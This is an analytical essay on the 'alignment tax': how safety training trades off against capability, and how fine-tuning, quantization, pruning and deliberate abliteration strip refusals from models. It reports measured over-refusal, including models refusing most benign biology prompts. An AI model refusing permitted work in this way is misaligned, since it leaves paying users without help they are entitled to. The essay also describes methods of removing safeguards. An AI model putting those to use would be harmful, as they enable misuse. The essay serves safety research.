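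But InstructGPT hardly tests the claim about refusals. During training, the contractors put helpfulness first even when a request might be harmful, and the finished model usually did what it was told. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but was more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be biased. OpenAI had made the model better at following instructions, which customers will pay for whatever those instructions are.

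### What changed with harmlessness and size

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained models for both helpfulness and harmlessness, collecting separate data for each. Crowdworkers chose the better of two answers for the helpfulness data, while for the harmlessness data they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful of two answers. The models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

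After safety training, the small models got worse at a wide range of standard tests, which Bai and colleagues call a severe alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when they answered without examples in the prompt. Among models that had already learned to program, small ones also lost skill and large ones gained it, so testing only small models would have led to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

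The bonus is also smaller than it sounds. With worked examples in the prompt, the large tuned models did about as well as the untuned ones. On programming, a good prompt alone raised the untuned model's score slightly more than the training did. So part of the gain probably came from making existing abilities easier to use, and a skilled customer could have got some of it without safety training. The crowdworkers had also compared answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models and put small ones at a disadvantage.

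Bai and colleagues found a clear conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and the reverse also held. Large reward models did better than small ones when trained on a mixture of both. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

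Anthropic trained one model to be both helpful and harmless, and another only to be helpful. Bai and colleagues describe the first as very helpful and the second as far easier to provoke into harm. In one comparison, crowdworkers preferred the safer model's answers to those of professional writers 56% of the time, against 51% for the helpful-only model. The researchers gave this result little weight because it didn't fit their other rankings. The mismatch presumably arose because the writers' prompts were unlike the crowdworkers' usual conversations.

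Developers can train helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A later Anthropic project, *Constitutional AI* (2022), started from helpful-only models and added harmlessness afterwards. A developer who wanted to sell a model that doesn't refuse requests could stop after the first stage.

### What commenters said to the essayists

One commenter thought that human feedback makes alignment worse by covering up failures. The training teaches a model to avoid actions people can recognise as bad, so anyone who judges it by how often it takes such actions will find little wrong, whatever problems remain. The tuned model also brings in more money, which funds more AI. The commenter gave the example of spam, where developers could use human feedback to train a model to catch spambots, but would find it easier to train one to act as a spambot.

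The essayists agreed that human feedback is far from perfect, that it probably won't work for much more capable systems, and that its success doesn't mean anyone has solved alignment. But they thought it plainly false that today's models would be safer without it. Without any such technique, a leading model might explain how to make anthrax to anyone who asked. The commenter wasn't persuaded and saw misuse as a normal downside of new technology.

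These positions are compatible, but the objection matters for competition because buyers can reward only the safety they can see. If training removes visible failures and leaves hidden ones, developers will keep the training, and buyers will get less safety than they think they are paying for.

Another commenter objected that a technique isn't free just because it has two uses. Suppose an agent reviews each plan before acting on it. The review catches mistakes, so a business would want it anyway, and the same step can check whether the plan would hurt anyone. The harm check costs almost nothing extra to build, but it makes the review slightly longer than one that checks only for cost and effectiveness, so it still carries a small tax.

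The essayists conceded that assigning a negative tax to a whole technique may be too simple. They still held the narrower view that a method invented for safety might improve other abilities so much that even "greedy capitalists" would have to adopt it, but they had no proven example. The candidates that excited them most, such as systems whose own goals include the goals of others, were speculative.

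One commenter argued that "useful" and "aligned" measure nearly the same thing in the GPT-4 comparison, since a model that ignores its instructions is neither. In the commenter's view, a real tax would look more like a base model that occasionally wrote brilliant code, sometimes with a hidden back door, while a tuned model reliably wrote beginner's code with no back door. Someone else pointed out, and the essayists accepted, that safety work could make models more useful on average while the quickest route to very powerful AI remained an unsafe one.

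### The safety tax on reasoning models

Later measurements often showed the opposite, especially for reasoning models, which are trained to write a chain of thought. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all descended from the same Qwen model, and gave each a short course of refusal training on 1,000 harmful questions. They tried two sets of answers. Those in DirectRefusal gave a brief stock thought and then refused, while those from SafeChain, an existing dataset, reasoned at length first. The researchers then measured each model's accuracy on hard mathematics and science questions, and how often it gave a harmful answer to 1,000 new harmful questions.

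For the main model, s1.1-32B, average accuracy on three tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain. DirectRefusal left the model less accurate than the Qwen model was before reasoning training. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8% with DirectRefusal and to 30.8% with SafeChain. If a business's tasks succeeded at the same rates as these tests, DirectRefusal would nearly double the cost of running the model per accepted result, and SafeChain would add about 13%.

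All three models took one of the tests, GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and training data | Change in accuracy (points) | Harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | −23.2 | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B, SafeChain | −7.1 | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| DeepSeek 32B, DirectRefusal | −15.2 | 50.7% → 6.3% |
| DeepSeek 32B, SafeChain | −1.0 | 50.7% → 42.1% |
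| LIMO 32B, DirectRefusal | −14.6 | 29.5% → 1.2% |
| LIMO 32B, SafeChain | −8.1 | 29.5% → 30.5% |

These results vary too much to support a regular trade-off, though Huang and colleagues read them as showing one that seems unavoidable when refusal training follows reasoning training. The LIMO model lost eight points after SafeChain training and became no safer. The DeepSeek model lost only one point, but its gain in safety was also modest. The researchers guess that SafeChain suited the DeepSeek model because a larger DeepSeek model had written the examples, so the training text was much like what the model already produced.

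The training was also crude. The safety data held only harmful questions, with no ordinary ones for the model to keep answering, and the experiment didn't use Ouyang and colleagues' remedy of mixing in ordinary text, or any similar one. DirectRefusal may also have taught the models to think briefly about everything, which would be enough to make them worse at mathematics. The experiment best measures how much ability models lose from quick, inexpensive safety training. DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight processors and SafeChain about fifteen. A small fine-tuner who wanted to restore refusals on a tight budget might well do something similar, and would then have a good commercial reason to undo it.

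Later researchers tried to make models safe with less loss of reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model towards refusing while it writes its own safety examples, then trains it on them. It reports a favourable balance of safety and reasoning on Qwen and DeepSeek models, which fits the guess about familiar text. *SAVeR²* (2026) selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers in ways that can be verified. It defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the same model before safety training, so a model whose score holds or improves has no tax. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one group found that shorter reasoning in the safety data gives a better balance. But DirectRefusal's reasoning was short too and it still did damage, so length alone probably isn't what matters. Another method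 freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training.

The best figures available show small losses. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, cites two methods. One blocks any change that would disturb the model's general abilities, and lowers scores by under 1% on most tests but by up to 2.67% on mathematics and programming. The other trains a small add-on instead of the full set of weights, and keeps losses within about 1%. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a marginal effect on general abilities and says minor adjustments should deal with it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that such methods reduce the alignment tax but leave a slight loss.

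None of these is a negative tax. SafeChain comes closest, since it claims that its data improved reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues checked this claim and found losses on all three of their own tests.

### When the tax can shrink

Young offers a theory of why the tax varies so much between tasks. A model turns text into a long list of numbers, which a mathematician can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each ability to another, and that training can move the model only a limited distance, *B*. If *α* is the angle between the safety direction and the direction of some ability, the tax rate for that ability is

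*τ* = cos² *α*

and the most safety a developer can add while leaving the ability unchanged is

*B* · √(1 − *τ*)

When the directions for safety and ability are at a right angle, the tax rate is zero and a developer can improve safety without reducing ability. At 120°, the rate is 0.25, and training directly towards safety loses half as much ability as the safety it gains. The developer can avoid that loss by training at a right angle to ability instead, which still gains 87% of the safety. The method that blocks disturbing changes roughly follows this second approach.

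Squaring the cosine removes its sign, however. An angle of 60° also gives a rate of 0.25, but the two directions then partly agree, so moving towards safety improves the ability. Young describes perfect agreement between the directions as an unavoidable trade-off, yet by the paper's own formula a gain in one is then a gain in the other. *τ* therefore measures how strongly safety and an ability are linked, but the sign of the cosine is needed to tell whether moving towards safety reduces the ability or improves it. Young treats the negative tax as a separate case, in which the improvement a developer wants in some ability also moves the model towards safety.

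The theory splits the tax rate into two parts, roughly

*τ* = *τ*₀ + *m*′ / *d*

where *d* is the number of dimensions and *m*′ the number of abilities that have nothing to do with safety. The second part exists because a model has to pack more concepts into its space than the space has dimensions, so unrelated ones end up slightly in each other's way. With 400 unrelated abilities and 4,000 dimensions it is 0.1, and doubling the dimensions halves it. (If the number of abilities grows as fast as the model, nothing is gained.) The first part, *τ*₀, comes from the tasks themselves, and no larger model will remove it. Young's examples are persuasive writing, which uses the same skills as manipulation, and advanced chemistry, which uses the same knowledge as making dangerous compounds. Arithmetic and translation should have only the part that shrinks.

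This would explain why Bai and colleagues' small models suffered and their large ones didn't. But Young warns against counting matches with older results as evidence, because many other theories would fit those results equally well. One of the claimed matches is also doubtful, because Young cites Huang and colleagues as finding that safety training harms reasoning more than other abilities, but that study tested accuracy only on reasoning.

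Young ran no experiments. He proposes measuring the angles before any safety training, then checking whether the abilities with the highest tax rates suffer most. He also proposes training one family of models at several sizes to see which taxes shrink and which level off. Even if both tests support the theory, it covers only small changes to a model and average requests. Young expects the tax to be higher for safety that must withstand determined attackers, the kind that jailbreaks test. The theory also takes the safety direction as given, so it can't show whether a developer has picked the right one.

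If Young is right about chemistry, developers would face little competitive pressure to reduce refusals in a shop's support agent, but much more in a laboratory's research assistant.

### Refusals that paying users meet

Accuracy tests don't measure over-refusal, which customers notice directly. Bai and colleagues ran into this problem early, when many of their models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Refusing to answer is an easy way to score well on harmlessness, and models learn it much more easily than being helpful. The data made this worse because crowdworkers had marked only the more harmful answer, so the models had no examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

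Recent refusal rates vary widely by subject. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages, with 3,600 answers per model. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, GPT-5.4 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03%, and Gemini-3-Flash none. GPT-4o's refusals were mostly in Zulu, where it refused 2% of questions, and Swahili, where it refused 1.5%. These counts are conservative because they include only answers that declined outright and offered nothing of substance. If each refusal took $5 of staff time, a medical service would lose about 2.2 cents per question with GPT-4o and 0.3 cents with GPT-5.4.

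*RefusalBench* (2026) reports very different results for biological research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the prompts that the benchmark classes as benign. That tier has only 12 prompts, each tried five times, but even the low end of the margin of error is 82%. Across all tiers, Opus refused 97.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 80.6%, while Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1%. Some of the Claude refusals may come from Anthropic's classifiers instead of the model's training, but the customer gets no answer in either case. Under one other framing of the prompts, Nova Pro's refusal rate rose to 86.7% and DeepSeek R1's to 31.1%.

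A biology laboratory would have an obvious reason to leave Anthropic for Mistral if Anthropic's models refused its benign requests. This competitive pressure on refusals comes from failed tasks rather than token prices. It needn't reduce safety, because a developer can win the laboratory back by getting better at telling benign requests from dangerous ones. *Mitigating Safety Tax* describes a training method that uses adversarial examples to make a model refuse more harmful questions and fewer harmless ones. Anthropic's redesigned classifiers also blocked less traffic while becoming harder to break.

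The developer could also make the model refuse less of everything, and the laboratory might not be able to tell the difference, because a model that answers every prompt gets a perfect score on a test of over-refusal. *HealMed* doesn't show which course OpenAI took between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, since it measured refusals of medical questions and not how either model handled dangerous requests. It also warns that the differences may reflect each provider's policies as much as the models.

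### Which parts pay for themselves

Whether a negative tax protects a safety feature depends on what happens when a business removes that feature and keeps everything else. Following instructions passes this test easily, as the preference for InstructGPT shows. Truthfulness passes on somewhat thinner evidence, chiefly the halving of invented facts. These two qualities are what make the comparison between GPT-4 and its base model so lopsided. But neither is one of the four safety features, and a business that strips the refusals from a tuned model isn't trying to get rid of either. (Whether the stripping damages them by accident is a separate matter.)

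Whether refusals make a model more useful to its buyer depends largely on who is asking. When a stranger asks a shop's support agent for a nerve-gas recipe, refusing loses the shop no sale and spares it an embarrassing transcript. Ouyang and colleagues' raters judged the tuned models' answers more suitable for a customer assistant, so there is a market for models that treat the public decently. A laboratory is in a different position because the person the model refuses is also the one paying for it.

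No study here shows that refusal training makes a model more useful than helpfulness training alone would. Anthropic's comparison with the professional writers suggests that it does, but Anthropic's researchers discounted that result. There is better evidence that careful refusal training lowers scores by around 1% on many tests and somewhat more on mathematics and programming. A shop would barely notice a 1% loss and would have to pay to host an edited model to recover it, so it may be nearly as likely to keep the refusals as it would be if refusal training improved the model. The exception is work in which the model often refuses legitimate requests.

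These experiments tested only training, so they are not evidence that classifiers, monitoring or oversight hooks have a negative tax. Logging an agent's actions doesn't improve the replies customers receive, so it can pay for itself only if the shop uses the logs, for example to find out why the agent keeps cancelling the wrong orders. The commenter's example of the agent that reviews its own plans suggests that a business could cheaply get more from such checks by adding the search for harm to a review it already wants. A person who approves refunds might also cover some of their own cost by catching ordinary mistakes.

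## How fine-tuning and compression remove refusal training

A model can lose its refusals even when nobody is trying to remove them. A business may fine-tune a model to write in its own style, or shrink it to fit on cheaper hardware, and find that it now answers far more harmful requests. Other people remove refusals on purpose and publish the modified models. Saving money therefore explains only some of these losses.

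### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Researchers have known since 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Both models gave more harmful answers afterwards, although neither collection is meant to teach anything harmful.

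The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo matters because OpenAI has never released that model's weights. A deployer that rents a model can't edit its refusals directly, but it can weaken them by accident if the provider sells fine-tuning. OpenAI checks customers' training data for harmful examples, but harmless data can weaken refusals and still pass the check.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured the effect more carefully in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, two open-weight models small enough for ordinary hardware, on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, with no safety-related questions. They made five passes through the data, saved the model after each pass, and did each run with five different random seeds, which set details such as the order of the examples. Including a follow-up experiment, this gave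 150 versions. They gave each version 440 unsafe requests and used another model to count how many it fulfilled.

Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of unsafe requests fulfilled in every combination of model and data. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 answers. Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model repeatedly, and they varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. A fine-tuner who runs the test once may therefore get a reassuring or an alarming result by chance, and results from an earlier version of a model are weak evidence about the current one.

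In the follow-up experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human answers with ones the Llama model had written. Training on these did much less damage, so the cause seems to be unfamiliar content or style rather than training itself. This fits the guess, made about reasoning models, that safety training does the least damage when its text resembles what the model already writes.

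A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a harmless answer. When the researchers asked for hate speech, the fine-tuned Mistral model's answers became more toxic on average. The toxicity of the Llama model's answers hardly changed, even though it refused less often. One of the Llama model's answers technically did what the prompt asked but was essentially harmless.

Losing refusals doesn't itself save anyone money. A fine-tuner can save only by not testing or repairing the new model, and testing is cheap. Using GPT-5.6 Sol to judge 440 answers would cost about $10, or $50 for five repeats, if each answer cost 2.2 cents, the model's price for a support request. Paying a person $30 an hour to judge them at one answer a minute would cost $220. A firm that can afford to fine-tune a model can usually afford this, so cost is a poor explanation for skipping the test. Fraser and colleagues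 think most well-intentioned developers don't know that their model has become less safe.

### What repair costs

A fine-tuner whose model does badly on the test has a harder decision, because repair takes skill and may make the model worse at its job. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, looked for a repair that avoids most of both problems. They used five published models that other people had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Their method, SPECTRA, finds the pattern of activations that goes with refusal in the original model and edits the fine-tuned model's weights to strengthen that pattern. The edit has a large effect when the model's activations resemble those for harmful prompts, and little effect otherwise.

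The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered before and after the repair. The last column shows how much more often each model refused harmless instructions after the repair, in a test of 1,000.

| Fine-tuned model | General requests | Requests in its own field | Change in false refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 |
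| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 71.8% → 7.0% | +1.3 |

A fine-tuner who used only a standard public safety test would have seen no problem with the Llama models, which refused all 100 ordinary harmful requests. But the models answered between 8% and 29% of harmful requests in the field they were fine-tuned for, which is where their customers are most likely to make such requests.

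The repair needs no further training and in most cases reduced the models' abilities only slightly. Scores on field-specific tests rose or fell by about three points at most. Gemma's finance model lost the most general ability, falling from 91% to 86% on one test of yes-or-no questions, but it had also been by far the least safe before the repair. The repair worked less well against determined attackers. It reduced one automated attack's success rate against the Llama law model from 66% to 43%.

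Other repair methods could hurt a business much more by making its model refuse harmless requests. When Chhabra and colleagues applied five of them to the same models, false refusals rose by between 7.5 and 94 points on average. This comparison comes from SPECTRA's inventors, and the other methods may do better when their own inventors tune them. SPECTRA also needed some tuning for each model. Still, a fine-tuner who picked one of the worse methods would have a strong commercial reason to undo it.

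Protecting refusals during fine-tuning is another option, though here the losses are easier to see. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) penalises changes to the part of the model's activations associated with refusal and leaves the rest free to change. The paper tests this method against a small deliberate attack, in which models are trained on just ten harmful examples. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. LoRA, the usual way to fine-tune with little compute, trains a small add-on and does nothing to protect refusals. Attack success is given as a range across three sets of harmful prompts.

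| Method | Attack success | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 69–75% | 76.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 22–27% | 73.0% |
| RepBend | 11–15% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 1–2% | 67.0% |

Each step towards safety lowers accuracy by a few points. If a business's tasks succeeded at these rates, RefusalGuard would raise its cost per accepted result by about 13% compared with LoRA. A firm with thin margins might well refuse to pay this alignment tax. But fine-tuning data with ten harmful examples is a harsher test than a shop's product descriptions, so a firm with harmless data could perhaps use much weaker protection.

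Real business data may sit somewhere in between, because a firm that trains on old customer chats or staff emails will pick up some abuse and prejudice with them. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model that reads images as well as text, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it unrelated questions about other pictures, and a second model scored the worst of three answers from 0 (fine) to 100 (severely misaligned). The original model averaged 1.4. It averaged 70.7 after training on racist answers alone, and 39.1 when these made up only a tenth of the data. (The paper reports exactly the same figure and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a different experiment with a smaller add-on, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.)

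As a repair, more training on harmless answers lowered the scores further than steering the model's activations did, but neither method removed the learned behaviour completely. The model that scored 70.7 on questions with pictures scored 41.2 on questions with text alone, so a deployer who tested only with text would have underestimated the damage.

### Rounding the weights

Unlike fine-tuning, compression is done mainly to save money. The most common form is quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, and a little over 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, where each weight can take only one of sixteen values. The smaller copy fits on cheaper hardware and often runs faster. For a business that hosts its own model, this lowers *m*, the cost of running the model for one attempt.

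A business that compresses a model may check that its answers are still good and assume that it still refuses what it used to refuse. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption on six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, compressed in up to eight formats. Six of the formats belong to GGUF, a family popular on personal computers, and range from about 8 bits per weight down to 2. The other two, AWQ and GPTQ, are 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights.

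| Format | Models tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) | Quality held but refusals fell by 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 16.4 | 1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

(A language model judged the refusals in the third column, and the last column relies on a separate refusal measure, so the two don't match exactly.)

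Compressing a model to as few as 4 bits in the GGUF formats barely reduces refusals, though Kadadekar still rejected one of the six 4-bit versions on other grounds and treats 5 bits as the cautious limit. AWQ and GPTQ reduced refusals far more at a similar size. With GPTQ, Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 68 points, while its score for answer quality rose by more than eight. That score measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. Rounding shouldn't improve a model that much, so the score may have risen because the style of the answers changed, which would be another reason not to rely on it.

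Compression can also reduce quality and refusals together, as AWQ and GPTQ did in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Any business would notice the drop in quality and discard the compressed copy. The versions in the last column are more worrying because they would pass an ordinary quality check.

A deployer can avoid the bad cases by using slightly more memory. The 4-bit GGUF format uses about 5 bits per weight, including metadata, and AWQ uses about 4.5, so they save 69% and 72% of the memory needed at 16 bits, respectively. Speed and software also matter when a business chooses a format. But price competition hardly requires anyone to accept a 50-point fall in refusals, and a deployer who did so probably chose the format without knowing its effect on refusals.

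It would be convenient if everyone could use the safe format and stop testing. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gives reasons for doubt. The study compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their compressed copies, and registered its main tests before collecting the data. Each copy received the same prompts as its original, so the change in the rate of harmful answers is

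(*a* − *b*) / *n*

where *a* is the number of prompts that only the copy answers, *b* the number that only the original answers, and *n* the total.

Compression made Llama-3.2-3B more cautious on a set of 400 jailbreak prompts. The default 4-bit copy complied in 13 cases where the original refused, and refused in 54 where the original complied, a net drop in compliance of about 10 percentage points. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Compression had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply. The model continued into harmful content 24% of the time after compression, up from 18% before. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

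The verdicts for 8-bit copies differed from those for the original on 3% to 10% of prompts, but about as many changed in each direction, so the overall rate stayed within about a percentage point. A deployer who found a few prompts that the copy answered and the original refused would therefore learn very little about the overall effect of compression.

Rounding adds a small error to each weight, and Kaya also tested whether other errors of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffling the errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise, shifted the models by up to several points in either direction but by close to zero on average. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shift, and scaling them changed it almost in proportion. So the effect depends on the particular pattern of rounding, which differs from one copy to the next. 4-bit GGUF rounding shifted neither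 Llama nor Qwen, but another 4-bit format shifted Qwen.

This explains why earlier studies disagreed. It also creates extra work for anyone who publishes a new compressed copy. They have to test it, because neither the number of bits nor the loss of ability predicts how its refusals will change.

Compression can also increase over-refusal, the refusal of safe requests. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports how often small models refused 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. The average rate changed little, from 18.6% at 16 bits to 19.6% at 8 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But at 4 bits the rate rose by 22 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A business that compressed Qwen2.5-0.5B to save on hardware might lose more money by refusing customers than it saved.

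A provider can also compress the key-value cache, which stores a model's processing of the text so far, without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on six models with 520 harmful requests. At 8 and 4 bits, every model's refusal rate stayed within two points of the original. At 3 bits, DeepSeek-7B's rate fell from 94% to 48%, while the other five models stayed within five points of their original rates. At 2 bits, Gemma-2-9B's rate fell from 99% to 8% and Mixtral's from 73% to 6.5%.

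Refusal rates were steady at 4 bits, but some individual responses changed. Mistral-7B answered about 15% of the requests it had refused before compression, but its refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points because it began to refuse a similar number of others. A business that cares about one kind of request should therefore test that kind.

### Pruning and distillation

Pruning makes a model cheaper by removing parts of it. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), researchers removed whole layers from small models, and refusals fell in every model family. The original models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts, and the pruned ones between 29% and 51%.

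Pruning usually damages other abilities as well, so developers often follow it with recovery training and must choose what that training covers. The original Qwen model in this study refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Recovery training that included safety examples restored both kinds of refusal. Another method, which allocates the training text among different skills, allocated none to safety examples. The resulting model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and only 6% of harmless ones.

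This is the closest any of these experiments comes to safety being cut first. A limited budget went to other skills, which could happen without anyone objecting to refusals. The result would also suit many businesses better, since a model that refuses half its harmless requests is close to useless. Training that restored refusals of only unsafe prompts would serve both businesses and the public, but neither recovery method achieved this.

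Pruning can also strengthen refusals when it is designed to. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that removing weights selected for their role in unsafe answers raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) reports that a Llama 2 chat model with half its weights removed had a defence rate of 91.6%, slightly higher than the full model's rate with a safety warning added to its instructions. With the same method, Vicuna, a model with weaker safety training, had a defence rate of 6.3%. Pruning for safety can therefore preserve or strengthen existing refusals, but apparently can't create them.

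There is much less evidence on distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of models with weakened safeguards, used five unmodified models for comparison. One was DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model, a Qwen model trained further on text from the much larger DeepSeek R1. It complied with 39% of unsafe requests, while the other four each complied with 18% or less. This result comes from only one model and 50 prompts, but it fits the evidence on fine-tuning, because this kind of distillation is fine-tuning on another model's writing.

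### Deliberate removal

Some people remove refusals on purpose, either by training the model further on compliant answers or by abliteration, which edits the weights directly. Neither method is expensive. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that stripped most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Free software has since made abliteration much easier for non-specialists.

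The survey is the best evidence of how common this is. In September 2025, its author searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for words used to advertise missing safeguards, and found 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model) from 1,303 accounts. To check the labels, the author gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models. They complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Without DeepSeek's distilled model, the average for unmodified models would be about 14%.

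How well the removal worked depended on the kind of request, but not consistently on model size or compression. Compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75% on requests for help with fraud and manipulation, and rose least on prompts about prejudice. The survey's author suggests that the people who modify models may not care much about those prompts.

In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The earlier count of 8,608 covers every method of removal and includes models made for role-play, so the two figures can't be read as a trend. Both count uploads rather than distinct models, because people often convert one edited model into several formats and upload each separately.

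Five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads and the top twenty received 85.8%. Most of the large accounts seem to belong to individuals or small teams. One account hosted 1,593 of the repositories. Hugging Face could therefore restrict most downloads of these models by dealing with a few accounts, though their owners could move elsewhere.

The survey traced 43.1 million downloads, which is less impressive than it sounds, since one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. The modified models also made up less than 0.5% of the roughly two million models on the site.

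Download counts are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people are behind them. A program that downloads a model each time it starts on a new rented server can add hundreds of downloads for one user, while a company that downloads the model once and serves thousands of customers adds one. The site hid or didn't track the download count for 837 of the repositories. A download also doesn't show whether anyone ran the model, or whether they used it to write fiction, test a firm's security or plan a fraud. Once the model runs on someone's own computer, neither its developer nor Hugging Face can see what it does.

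### What an edited model can still do

If safety training reduces a model's abilities, removing it might restore them, which would be a commercial reason to remove it. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families before and after removing their refusals. They used multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, and scored the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, so that a refusal couldn't mask its knowledge.

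The Llama models scored about the same on the biology questions whether or not they still refused requests, answering between 55% and 85% correctly depending on their size. But compliance with dangerous requests rose from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. So the safety training had suppressed answers without removing the knowledge behind them, and removing that training recovered no measurable knowledge. The test didn't cover long reasoning, where other researchers have found that safety training reduces performance most, so removing it might recover more performance there.

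The effect on ordinary answers depended on how refusals were removed. Dombrowski and colleagues asked 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model rate the replies. Models that lost their refusals through fine-tuning typically scored 10 to 30 points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights directly left quality almost unchanged. If a 20-point fall reduced the share of acceptable answers from 90% to 70%, the cost per accepted result would rise by 29%, far more than most shops lose through over-refusal.

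The survey of Hugging Face also found that about 3% of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense, while the unmodified models produced none. Its author concludes that people can remove safeguards without making a model less capable, which may be roughly right for direct editing. But the survey tested the models only on unsafe requests, so it can't show how well they do a business's normal work.

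Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the danger by multiplying the share of questions a model answers correctly by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. In a hypothetical example, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly scores 0.04 if it complies 5% of the time and 0.76 if it complies 95% of the time. The same rise in compliance would take a smaller model that answers 55% correctly from about 0.03 to 0.52. The measure is crude, since answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping someone carry out a project. But it shows why removing refusal training matters more as open-weight models improve, even if it gets no easier.

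### Whether cost is the motive

Removing refusals saves nothing per token and can add hosting costs. If people still did it mainly to save money, companies that rent out models should be selling edited versions to price-conscious customers. The survey found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers' models. Hosting companies may also avoid such models because of reputational or legal risk, so the near-absence doesn't prove that demand is low. But it is hard to reconcile with a market in which everyone is trying to remove refusals to cut costs.

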